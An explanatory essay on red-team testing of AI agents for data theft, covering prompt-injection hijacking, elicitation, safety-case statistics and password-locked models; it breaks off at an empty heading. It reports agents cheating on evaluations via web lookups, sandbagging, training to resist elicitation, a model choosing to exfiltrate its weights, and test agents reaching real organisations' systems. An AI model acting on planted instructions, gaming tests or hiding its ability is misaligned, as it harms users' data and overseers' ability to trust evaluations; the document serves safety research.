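# Red-team tests of data exfiltration by AI agents as evidence about deployment risk

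## What these tests are and how they are set up

Red-team testing for data exfiltration checks, before an AI agent is deployed, whether anything could get it to move sensitive data to a place or person not authorized to have it. An AI agent here is a large language model that acts through tools, such as a command line, email or a browser, over many steps. A red team is a group of people who try to make a system fail so that they can measure its weaknesses.

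Suppose an insurance company wants an agent to answer its customers' emails. The agent has to read the customer database and send messages, and those two abilities together are enough for it to leak customer records. Before the launch, the developer builds a proxy environment, which is a copy of the workplace with the same tools and office rules but invented customers. A red team then spends, say, two weeks trying to get the agent to send the customer records to an outside address. If the team succeeds, the company has something to fix. If the team fails, the agent may be safe to deploy, but it's also possible that two weeks was too short or that the copy lacked something the real office has.

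### Four ways for data to leave

*Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of privacy risks in language models, defines exfiltration as the unauthorised transfer of sensitive data from one context to another. It names two ways this can happen: the model leaks the data unintentionally, or an attacker manipulates the system into revealing it. There are at least two other ways. A user can order the agent to steal data, and an agent can take data when nobody asked it to. The red team has to play a different role in each case.

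In the most direct tests, the user tells the agent to steal data, so nobody has to trick it. The red team plays a criminal or a dishonest employee who has got hold of a capable model. Many of these tests run on a cyber range, a simulated computer network where agents can practise attacks and testers can score them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes one range, The Last Ones, which represents a corporate network where the agent must extract sensitive data from a protected internal database. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent has to break into another machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions a challenge in which Claude played an employee of a made-up company who attacks the company's systems.

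In hijacking tests, the attacker is an outsider who cannot talk to the agent but can put text where the agent will read it, such as in an email, a file or a web page. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces the problem to the way developers build agents. The developer's trusted instructions and the outside material go into the model as one input, with no clear separation, so the model can treat a planted instruction as a legitimate one. CAISI ran its experiments in AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates four settings, including an office workspace and a bank. Each scenario pairs a legitimate task from an innocent user with a malicious task planted in the data. CAISI added scenarios in which the malicious task was mass data theft, such as sending all of a user's cloud files to an unknown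 recipient.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model.

Some tests examine whether an agent would cause harm on its own initiative, without an attacker. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests of how models behave under pressure, gives an agent a goal, simulated tools that would let it do something forbidden, and a pressure such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. The testers then watch whether it takes the forbidden shortcut. PropensityBench covers four fields of risk, including cybersecurity, so data theft is at most a part of it. A red team can also instruct or train a model to behave as a data-stealing agent would. This gives some idea of how far such an agent could get,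 but not of how likely an ordinary agent is to try.

The last route is a mistake by the agent, without any attack. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes a joint exercise by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. A second language model played an ordinary user, such as a frustrated customer who needed placating, while the agent under test handled tasks such as refunds, scheduling and staff onboarding. The testers looked for agents that failed to recognize inherently sensitive information such as passwords, sent internal notes to outsiders, or broke a company's data policy. They acknowledge that these categories overlap.

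A good result on one route doesn't show that an agent is safe on the others. An agent that refuses a thief's direct order might still follow an instruction in a supplier's email, and an agent that resists both might copy the wrong person into a message about somebody's medical leave. If a developer says only that a red team "could not get the agent to exfiltrate data", readers can't tell which routes the team tested.

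### What the red team is trying to measure

Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is what it tends to do. A test in which the user orders the theft measures almost only capability, since the wish to steal comes from the user. Tests of whether an agent leaks data by mistake or steals it on its own initiative mostly measure propensity. Hijacking tests measure both, because the agent has to follow the planted instruction and be competent enough to carry it out.

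An incapable agent can look like a well-behaved one, because an agent that never manages to send an email cannot leak anything in it. The Singapore and Korea testers encountered this problem. When an agent never reached the step at which a leak could happen, they marked that safety condition "not applicable" and left it out of the safety score. Without such a rule, the least capable model in a comparison can come out as the safest, and that finding will no longer hold once a more capable model replaces it.

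A model that gets one plain question and no tools may fail at something it could do with a better prompt and a command line. Elicitation means using instructions, tools, compute or training to get a model to show the most it can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, lists the common techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Testers write prompts that encourage the model to plan or break up the task, give it tools, or generate many answers and keep the best. They also build scaffolds, which are software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop, or have several copies of the model criticise one another's work. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. A hurried test can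 therefore miss a lot of ability. A test result below what the model could do with more or better elicitation is called under-elicitation.

How much effort a red team needs to put in depends partly on which attacker it is imitating. UK AISI notes that malicious actors differ in their skill with these techniques, their knowledge of the subject and the computing resources they can pay for. Two testers working for an afternoon can reasonably represent a bored employee, but they would poorly represent a well-funded criminal group.

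Developers run these tests partly to gather evidence for safety cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, for why a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. A safety case may consist wholly or partly of an inability argument, which is an argument that the model cannot cause the harm in question. In *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (January 2025), Korbak, Clymer and colleagues present a safety case with the premise that a red team has adequately elicited a model's ability to exfiltrate data. Whether such a premise is credible depends on how the testers set up the test.

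### The choices testers make, and why

Bengio and colleagues point out that a red team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can significantly change what the team finds, so two competent teams could test the insurance company's agent and reach different conclusions.

Testers must choose which version of the model to test. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, which makes capability harder to measure. An agent that refuses to steal the customer records scores zero whether or not it could have stolen them. Some developers therefore also test a "helpful-only" version. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) tested several helpful-only snapshots, meaning versions without safeguards or other harmlessness training, alongside snapshots with ordinary safety training and the final release candidate. The helpful-only version is the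 wrong one for measuring the released model's propensity to steal, because it lacks the training that is supposed to prevent stealing.

Safeguards are the filters and monitoring that a developer usually adds around a released model to block misuse, separate from its safety training. Testers of hacking ability routinely switch them off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), developers allow the institute, as a trusted tester, to disable the filters so that it can assess the maximum capability of the underlying model. Anthropic gives the same reason for its own tests, and adds that it needs a detailed picture of what a model can do in order to design suitable safeguards. In a later assessment, Anthropic called the practice standard for cybersecurity evaluations. A model tested without safeguards is not necessarily a helpful-only model. In the tests that Anthropic reviewed in July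 2026, the models had kept their safety training and lost only the filters and monitoring.

This reasoning seems right, within limits. If an agent cannot reach the data even with the filters off, the case for releasing it doesn't have to depend on the filters. Otherwise it does, and someone must also test the filters while they are on and under attack. A test without safeguards cannot substitute for a test of the product on sale. UK AISI cautions that its test conditions do not reflect how the public accesses these models. Anthropic adds that testing without safeguards is safe only if testers contain the evaluation properly. Its own tests failed to meet that condition in 2026, when agents got into the systems of real organisations.

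Testers also have to decide whether to tell the agent to take the data. They can do so to test its ability, but to learn what it tends to do, they have to leave the instruction out, or they will be measuring obedience. A third option is to train the model for the theft, typically by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task repeatedly and the training process rewards the attempts that work. According to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), this training is useful because prompts alone may fail to bring out the worst a model can do, particularly for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain for harmful ends. If a dangerous ability fails to appear even after training aimed at it, the developer can make a stronger safety case. However, the trained model is no longer the one the company will deploy. That hardly matters for a claim about what the deployed model is unable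 to do, but it makes the result nearly worthless as evidence of what the deployed model would choose to do.

The tools an agent needs depend on the route being tested. In The Last Ones, the agent plays a hacker and gets standard security-testing software plus some specialised additions. For office agents, the Singapore and Korea testers built simulated email, calendar, file and database services, modelled on widely used real ones, and half of their tasks required the agent to work across more than one service. They also tried to make the data realistic. In an earlier exercise, the phone numbers had been obviously fake and the websites had run on the testers' own machines, and the agents had tended to assume that the whole scenario was artificial. The testers found it hard to extrapolate from that behaviour to how the same agents would treat a real customer.

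Opinion has moved fastest on whether to give agents internet access. UK AISI used to allow it in its cyber ranges because a capable human attacker would have it and the agent might need to download tools. Apart from any danger, there was already a reason to doubt this practice, because agents can use the internet to cheat. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman reviewed CAISI's old test logs and found that agents had looked up answers to hacking challenges online. At least 0.3% of the logs for Cybench, a set of such challenges, contained a success that came from this kind of cheating. That share is small, but in each case the test counted skill at searching the web as hacking ability.

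After the incidents of 2026, both organisations changed their approach. UK AISI now wants testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out a default of no internet access for all cyber evaluations, which run inside a hardened sandbox (an isolated computing environment), with exceptions only by arrangement. Anthropic also asks testers to state in the prompt what is in and out of scope, and to phrase the limits as instructions. Testers should tell the agent that it must not use the internet, whereas in the earlier tests they told it that it had no internet access, which turned out to be false. These changes make the tests safer but in one respect less realistic. In a sealed network, testers must either simulate an external destination for the stolen data or count the theft as complete once the agent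 obtains the secret. Capture-the-flag challenges take the second approach, so they measure whether an agent can reach the data but provide less evidence about whether it could then get the data out past a company's defences.

Another setting is the token budget, which limits how much text a model may read and write in one attempt. Tokens are the fragments of words in which language models process text, and a larger budget requires more computing time and money. The attack in The Last Ones takes 32 steps. An agent with a small budget may run out halfway through, and its log will look much like that of an agent that got stuck. The runs that *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* analyses therefore had large total budgets, of up to 100 million tokens, and software that condensed the agent's earlier text so that it could keep going. In the office tests, the Singapore and Korea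 testers cut off any run that exceeded a set number of turns, to stop agents from getting caught in loops. That limit is reasonable for a routine refund but would be poorly suited to a test of what a determined thief could achieve.

How much an attacker can learn from failed attempts matters as much as the attacker's budget. Many hijacking tests use a fixed list of known attacks and try each one once, whereas real attackers look at what went wrong and try something else. CAISI and UK AISI developed new attacks specifically for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On tasks the red team had not used during development, the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. The 11% result alone would have made the model look fairly robust. Repeating attacks also helped. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt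 to 80% after CAISI had tried each attack 25 times. The number of tries a real attacker gets depends on the deployment. An outsider who can email an agent every day for a year gets many, but may get only one if the first failure alerts the security staff.

The tests also differ in how they define success. The Last Ones groups its 32 steps into nine milestones and scores an agent by how many it reaches, so an agent that gets most of the way to the database earns most of the credit without stealing anything. In a safety case, partial credit is useful as a warning, because an agent that reached eight milestones could be a small improvement away from the data, while one that reached none is a long way from it. In the hijacking tests, an attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. CAISI warns against averaging over these tasks, because one may be sending a harmless email to a stranger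 and another stealing a user's largest files. Even a low success rate on the theft can be the most important result.

To test for accidental leaks, the Singapore and Korea testers wrote 5 to 15 conditions for each task, covering both correct work and safe handling of data. Where possible, they phrased these as factual yes-or-no checks, such as "No API keys were disclosed in any email" (an API key is a kind of password for software). They preferred this to asking whether anything sensitive had leaked, which leaves too much to the judge's interpretation. The judge, another language model, still sometimes recorded a failure when an agent had looked at sensitive information but disclosed it to no one. Office agents routinely have to look at sensitive information, so a test that counts looking as leaking will fail any agent that does its job.

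Automatic scorers can also count failures as successes. Hamin and Edelman found that one gave agents credit for crashing a target server when the task was to exploit a particular weakness in it. At least 4.8% of the logs from one of CAISI's internal benchmarks contained a success of this kind. A task may also be broken so that nobody could solve it, in which case failing it is not evidence that an agent lacks the ability being tested. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to confirm beforehand that each challenge is solvable. Its stated reason is safety, since agents given an impossible task tend to look for other ways to complete it, but the same check is needed before treating a failure as evidence of inability.

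### Two gaps

Even if the insurance company's red team did all of this well and never achieved a theft, one might still be possible. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for handling severe risks, treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. *The Elicitation Game* notes many cases in which people drew hidden abilities out of models, sometimes long after release. The model may also have performed below its ability on the test, a behaviour known as sandbagging, which Bengio and colleagues report from experiments. So while one successful theft proves that theft is possible in that set-up, a failed attempt shows only that this team didn't manage it with these tools and this budget. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about red-teaming in general, that a team's failure to find a risk doesn't show the risk is low, particularly if the team had limited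 access or resources.

The other gap is between the proxy environment and the real one, and better elicitation does not close it. A red team could spend 100 million tokens attacking a copy of the office and still miss the real route for a theft, because the copy lacks the shared folder through which the data would leave. The test can also overstate the danger, because an agent tested with the safeguards off may succeed in a theft that the released product's filters would have blocked. There is no general way to tell which error is larger. The better an agent can tell the copy from the real environment, the weaker the evidence its good behaviour there provides. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from deployment, and that tests before release often fail to predict behaviour after it. Even with a perfect copy, a few hundred runs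 could miss a theft that is rare enough. Anthropic, looking back on tests that had not predicted what its models went on to do, said that building evaluations representative of behaviour in deployment is an open research problem.

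## From a test result to a claim about deployment

Say the insurance company's red team ran the agent 300 times in the copied office and never got the customer records out. The developer now wants to tell the company that a theft from the real office is unlikely. To get there from the test result, it needs four premises:

1. The red team measured its success rate correctly, so zero recorded thefts means zero thefts.
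2. The red team got at least as much out of the model as the model could show in deployment.
3. The copied office was no harder to steal from than the real one.
4. The developer extended the measured rate cautiously to the volume of real use.

If all four are true, the real chance of a theft is no higher than the developer calculated, within the sampling error it allowed for. If any is false, the calculated figure may be too low.

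### How the argument fails

Scoring that looks careful can still be wrong. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) made 225 automated attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 and used another language model to judge the replies. The judge counted 40% of the attacks as successes. One of the researchers then read every flagged reply and found no usable harmful content. The judge had often misclassified neatly structured refusals as compliance. Such errors make a safe model look dangerous. Missed thefts are a greater threat to a safety argument, and the researcher's check couldn't have found any because it covered only flagged replies. If a scorer misses half of all thefts, the true rate is double the measured one.

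In an example of failed elicitation from the same paper, the researchers gave a very small model, with 1.2 billion parameters, a program containing nine planted flaws. With a full set of hand-built tools, the model found all nine. Without them, it found none that a crash test could confirm. Riegler and colleagues conclude that testers should credit hacking ability to the model and its scaffold together, not to the model alone. A claim about deployment therefore depends on who controls the scaffold. A criminal who rents the model can build any tools they like, so a red team that tested the bare model would have missed what that criminal could do. An outsider trying to hijack the insurer's agent by email can't change its tools, so a red team imitating that outsider only has to match their skill at writing emails.

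If the copied office is harder to steal from than the real one, a clean test may be almost no evidence about the real one. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) proves that without some assumption linking the two settings, a clean test puts no limit on the rate of harm in deployment. Suppose all the harm comes from one type of input that is very rare in the test but almost always present in deployment. The test will then come back clean even though the deployment goes wrong nearly every time. Real mismatches are usually milder, but the developer still has to argue for the link, because the test can't establish it. A copy that is easier to steal from than the real office weakens the argument less, since it only makes the developer too cautious.

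The last premise fails when a developer treats a low rate per task as a low risk overall.

### How much clean runs can show

If the true chance of a theft in one run is p, the chance that n independent runs all end without a theft is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n clean runs, the 95% upper limit on the theft rate is therefore about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The 300 clean runs are consistent with a theft rate of up to 1%. Kaur's exact figures are 299 clean runs for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

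The true rate may be far below the limit, or zero, but tests without a failure can't establish that. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 runs of a model typically produce no failure, and that observing none does not establish the failure rate.

The chance of at least one theft in N tasks is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 1%, that is about 95% over 300 tasks. So the insurer's clean record is compatible with an agent that would probably leak something in its first 300 emails. The table shows the worst case compatible with each clean record if the agent handles 10,000 tasks.

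| Clean runs in the test | 95% upper limit on the theft rate | Chance of at least one theft in 10,000 tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 10% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |

To keep the chance of a theft below 1% over 10,000 tasks, the developer needs a theft rate of about one in a million per task, and showing that takes about three million test runs without a theft. Kaur uses 100,000 trials as the upper limit for a feasible benchmark. Measuring a low rate precisely takes even more runs than showing that it is low. According to *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about ten million samples.

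N has to count the same kind of event as the test runs. If every run was a hijacking attempt, p is the success rate per attempt, and N is the number of attempts the agent will face. If an insurer receives 20 malicious emails among 10,000 ordinary ones, N is 20 for hijacking, and a 1% success rate gives about an 18% chance of at least one theft. For accidental leaks, any of the 10,000 tasks could go wrong, so N is 10,000.

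All this arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent. Red-team runs seldom are, because testers often write a few attacks and then vary the wording. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per attack and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variants per attack and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The insurer's 300 runs would then count as about 88 independent runs, and the upper limit would rise from 1% to roughly 3.4%.

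The correction reduces the sample size more when the attackers are skilled humans. If an expert sends a hundred probes, each building on the last, Kaur counts them as one trial because they depend on each other. By that standard, a red team that spent its whole two weeks refining one line of attack has a sample size of 1. If that attack failed, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of successful exfiltration is 95%.

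Such a campaign can still be good evidence, but the developer has to weigh it differently. Kaur asks how often the same procedure succeeds against a model known to have the dangerous ability (a positive control), and how often against an acceptable one. With hypothetical rates of 90% and 10%, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is dangerous to a ninth of what they were, about as much as a fixed list of 4,400 prompts would for a harm that occurs at a rate of one in a thousand. With hypothetical rates of 90% and 85%, it cuts the odds by only a third. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. Without that figure, nobody can tell how strong the evidence from a failed campaign is.

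Kaur also defends clean results against people who dismiss them. If the question is whether a harm occurs in 1% of cases or 0.5%, 520 clean trials are stronger evidence than a single observed failure. If the question is whether it occurs in one case in 10,000 or half that, the single failure provides about 26 times as much evidence as the 520 clean trials.

Estimating the risk of thefts that take many steps requires another assumption, about how much progress an agent loses when it fails. Testers sometimes test each stage of a long task separately, starting the agent from a prepared position. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes a published test of this kind, in which a Gemini model failed all ten runs at each of four stages. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning of the task, those 40 failures support 97.5% confidence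 that its chance of completing the task is below 1% over up to 169 attempts at individual stages. If the agent keeps each stage it has passed, they support the same claim for only up to ten attempts.

Repeated attempts raise the risk faster when progress survives a failure. Let p be a small chance of passing any one stage, k the number of stages and B the number of attempts. The chance of finishing is about Bp^k when failures erase all progress, and about (Bp)^k/k! when progress survives. A thief who still has a stolen password after a failed attempt is closer to the second case, and a developer who assumed the first would greatly underestimate the risk. Both estimates assume that the chances of success measured from prepared positions are at least as high as those in deployment, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test doesn't check this assumption.

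### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Most developers cannot do three million runs, so researchers have looked for ways to predict rare failures from fewer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led from Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from the fact that a prompt that fails to produce a harmful answer once may still produce it one time in 10,000. They call the chance that a prompt produces such an answer its elicitation probability, and they measure it by sampling many answers or by using the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.

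Most of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that these highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. When they plot these scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, the points fall roughly on a straight line. They extend the line to forecast the worst prompt in 10,000 or 100,000. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods.

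They can also use the extended line to calculate the chance of at least one harmful answer across all prompts. The formula is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability that prompt i produces a harmful answer and ∏ means multiplying over all prompts. This is the earlier volume formula with a separate rate for each prompt. In their experiments, the combined probability could be high even when no single prompt was likely to produce a harmful answer.

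They tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with up to 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 substances. When they used a test of 900 prompts to forecast the worst prompt among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. But the average error across those settings was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). The forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must therefore often have been far off, and a developer relying on a single forecast can't tell whether it is one of them.

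One experiment came closer to testing data theft. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was to exfiltrate its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) or other important information, along with questions about seeking power and avoiding shutdown. They varied the standing instructions that tell the model its job, and forecast how likely it would be to pick the bad option under the worst instructions. The forecasts were off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error rose to 0.14 when no instructions in the test had made the bad option the more likely choice, which is when a developer would most want a forecast. The researchers caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended use.

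The method assumes that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as prompts in the test, and that attackers don't adapt. It also needs enough test data to reach the extreme part of the distribution. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test, although they expect the method to extend further. Most of their probabilities took little computation because each concerned a single reply. An office agent reads, searches and writes over dozens of steps, so its testers would have to repeat whole runs instead of measuring one reply.

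Others have since built on the idea. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses estimates of harm for each query to predict the worst case among unseen queries, and *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model so that its extreme risks are easier to forecast. Such methods are still needed. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's method of simulating deployment loses resolution once events become rare enough. All this work makes it easier to extend a measured rate to a large volume of use, which is the fourth premise, but it does not strengthen the elicitation premise.

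### Lower bounds and upper bounds

The 3/n figure is an upper limit on how often this model succeeds with these tools and this budget. Suppose the red team allowed a million tokens per run, but the theft takes five million. Three million runs without a theft would put the agent's success rate at that budget below one in a million. An attacker who pays for five million tokens might still succeed on most attempts. More runs at the original budget would reduce sampling error, but they would not reveal this risk, because the agent would still be under-elicited.

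An inability argument needs an upper bound on a model's ability, but a capability test provides only a lower bound. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have elicited all of a model's capabilities. Its example is a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first scored only 5% at exploiting a common type of software flaw, which the paper attributes to poor elicitation.

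The same paper concedes that an agent stealing data on its own initiative might use an ability that no tester found. Testing for misuse is also difficult, but testers only have to cover the abilities that people could draw out of the model, and a developer can at least study criminals' tools and budgets.

### The cyber inability template

Developers of early frontier models relied mostly on inability arguments. *Safety Cases* (2024) set out a standard form of this argument, in which a red team works out how a model could cause harm, designs test tasks that the model would have to manage before it could cause that harm, and shows that it fails them even after fine-tuning (further training) on those tasks. Two of its premises are that fine-tuning reliably brings out the relevant abilities, and that the red team is about as good as real users, and the AI systems themselves, at finding harmful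 strategies.

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (November 2024) worked this form out in detail for hacking. Their top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, which they break down into specific threats, such as the system helping a person without hacking skills to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. For each threat, they choose test tasks, mostly capture-the-flag challenges, and set a score that represents the next level of human skill. The system passes if it can't raise the unskilled person to that score. They reason that a system too weak for the easiest threats is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere, so developers need to test at least those.

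The template includes an explicit claim that the testers did not under-elicit the model, with separate parts for ordinary lack of effort and sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues list "defeaters", or reasons the claim might be false. For example, testers can't see every improvement that attackers make to their tools, and a government might have better training data than the testers do. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting a conservative pass mark to address both problems.

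Parts of the template are out of date. It described sandbagging as hypothetical and the models of the time as very unlikely to be capable of it, but experiments have since produced it. The top claim is also much harder to make for the strongest models. Riegler and colleagues recount that in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos preview completed the whole attack in The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. An inability argument can still work for a weaker model.

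The safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. In cases of this type, they argue, developers call a system safe because they found no problems at the point of deployment. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduce the chance of harm, and flight tests are only one part of the case. By this reasoning, the insurer would ask why the agent can read the whole customer database at all. Restricting its access would make a large theft harder whether or not the red team had found the model's best performance.

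Goemans and colleagues also acknowledged that their template treats each claim as either true or false, and proposed attaching probabilities. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this on a seven-component fragment of the template about noticing a new kind of attack and taking the system offline within a week. To have 95% confidence in the whole fragment, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. They doubted that anyone could be that confident in claims about uncertain future events.

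By the same arithmetic, if the developer has 90% confidence in each of the insurer's four premises, it has about 66% confidence in all four together. It would need nearly 99% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. Extra test runs help only a little. For example, if the developer has a 10% doubt about elicitation, that doubt will still be 10% after three million clean runs.

Multiplying the numbers assumes that the doubts are independent, and Barrett and colleagues warn that they often aren't. A rushed red team may well have scored the runs badly, failed to draw out the agent's full abilities and built a poor copy of the office. Multiplying also penalizes thoroughness, because each additional claim a careful developer writes down lowers the product.

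Barrett and colleagues also estimated how likely the template's defeaters were to hold, using 50 copies of GPT-4o mini in the roles of experts from different fields. The estimates were 73% that attackers' better data would undermine the evaluation, 62% that testers would know too little about attackers' improvements, and 19% that a scheming model would get past fine-tuning. The simulated panel had done well on 100 general forecasting questions, but these estimates are guesses from one small model, and the close agreement between repeated runs shows only that the guesses are consistent. The first two defeaters look like serious problems, but a safety case would need better evidence for its probabilities.

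### Adding a margin

A developer can reply that it doesn't need to know exactly how capable the model is. If the model falls far enough short of a theft in the test, the margin allows for some under-elicitation, and frequent retesting will show when that margin is running out. The conservative pass marks of Goemans and colleagues rest on this reasoning. It is a good reply if the developer can justify the size of the margin.

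A success rate of zero is a poor starting point for a margin, because any multiple of zero is still zero. Giving partial credit for the stages of an attack, as in The Last Ones, provides a more useful baseline. For example, a developer could report that the agent completed two of nine stages and that five would be worrying, and others could then examine the gap.

Measurements of how much ability better elicitation has added on similar tasks would best support the size of that gap. Testers have made such measurements in simulated company networks. If better tools have typically added one stage, a gap of three stages is reasonable. A positive control would also help, because a red team that reliably recovers an ability known to be present has probably not missed much in a similar model. Evidence that further elicitation adds less and less would help too. Goemans and colleagues want testers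 to keep improving prompts, tools and training until the gains tail off, and ideally to stop only when they know of no method likely to add much more. A developer should also state the budget it assumes an attacker has.

None of this accounts for a sudden jump. The small model in Riegler and colleagues' experiment went from none of the nine flaws to all of them when it got its tools, and a modest margin above zero would not have allowed for that. Sandbagging is a separate problem, because gaps measured on models that were trying their best can't be used to estimate the gap for a model that is holding back.

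Retesting lets a developer work with a smaller margin, provided each round includes the tools and techniques that have appeared since the last one. Repeating the same test increases the sample size but does not improve elicitation. The developer must also be able to act on a bad result. The insurer can switch its agent off in an afternoon, but nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. Even for a model that stays on the developer's servers, Goemans and colleagues list commercial pressure against withdrawing it as a way their safety case could fail. If thieves learn of a better method before the next test, they may take the customer records before the red team discovers that method.

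## Experiments on models with a known hidden ability

When the insurance company's red team fails to get the customer records out, nobody can check what the team missed, because the agent's true ability is unknown. A score of 20% on a hacking test may be the most the model can achieve, or the model may be capable of 60%. Sandbagging is hard to spot for the same reason. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that testers have to measure it against the model's real capability, which they might not know.

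Researchers get around this by hiding an ability themselves. They train a model that can do a task to do it badly unless the prompt contains a password. Anyone with the password can measure the full ability, and testers without it try to reach the same score by other means. If a model scores 20% without the password and 60% with it, a method that raises the score to 50% without the password has recovered 30 of the 40 missing points, or 75% of the gap. Testers can't calculate that figure for an ordinary model. This kind of experiment is also the kind of positive control that Kaur wants developers to report.

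Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. A model organism is useful only if it resembles the models it stands in for. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes criteria for this, including that the model reliably shows the planted behaviour and remains about as capable in general as the model it came from. The second criterion is needed because training can damage a model's abilities instead of hiding them. Several of the earlier studies that the paper reviews reported how reliably the model showed the planted behaviour but not whether it had kept its general capability.

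### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues introduced the design in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) because few natural cases of failed elicitation were known. They say that a model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words like a professional, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary. A capability is hidden from a developer who doesn't know which prompts work.

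To build a locked model, the researchers trained a strong model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. The trained model answers like the weak one unless the prompt contains the password. They did this for programming, mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions and critiques of faulty code, using models with about 7 billion parameters.

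Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to unlock the models without the password by fine-tuning them on correct answers. For tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. They suggest this is because a one-letter answer carries less information and is easier to memorise.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below what it could do with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of evaluations such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used training on demonstrations from an earlier Claude to try to draw out hacking ability. On the code critiques, the locked model stayed far below its performance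 with the password even after training on good demonstrations, probably because it couldn't imitate them well.

Testers who have no demonstrations but can recognise a correct answer can use reinforcement learning. In one version, the locked model attempted 640 problems per round, the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers, and they repeated this for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the ability in programming and critiques if the locked model already produced some decent answers. In mathematics, the locked model had learned to imitate a model so weak that it seldom found a correct solution, so training had few correct answers to reinforce. *Exploration Hacking* later showed that models can be trained to resist elicitation by reinforcement learning, although training on demonstrations quickly recovered the suppressed abilities.

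### The auditing game

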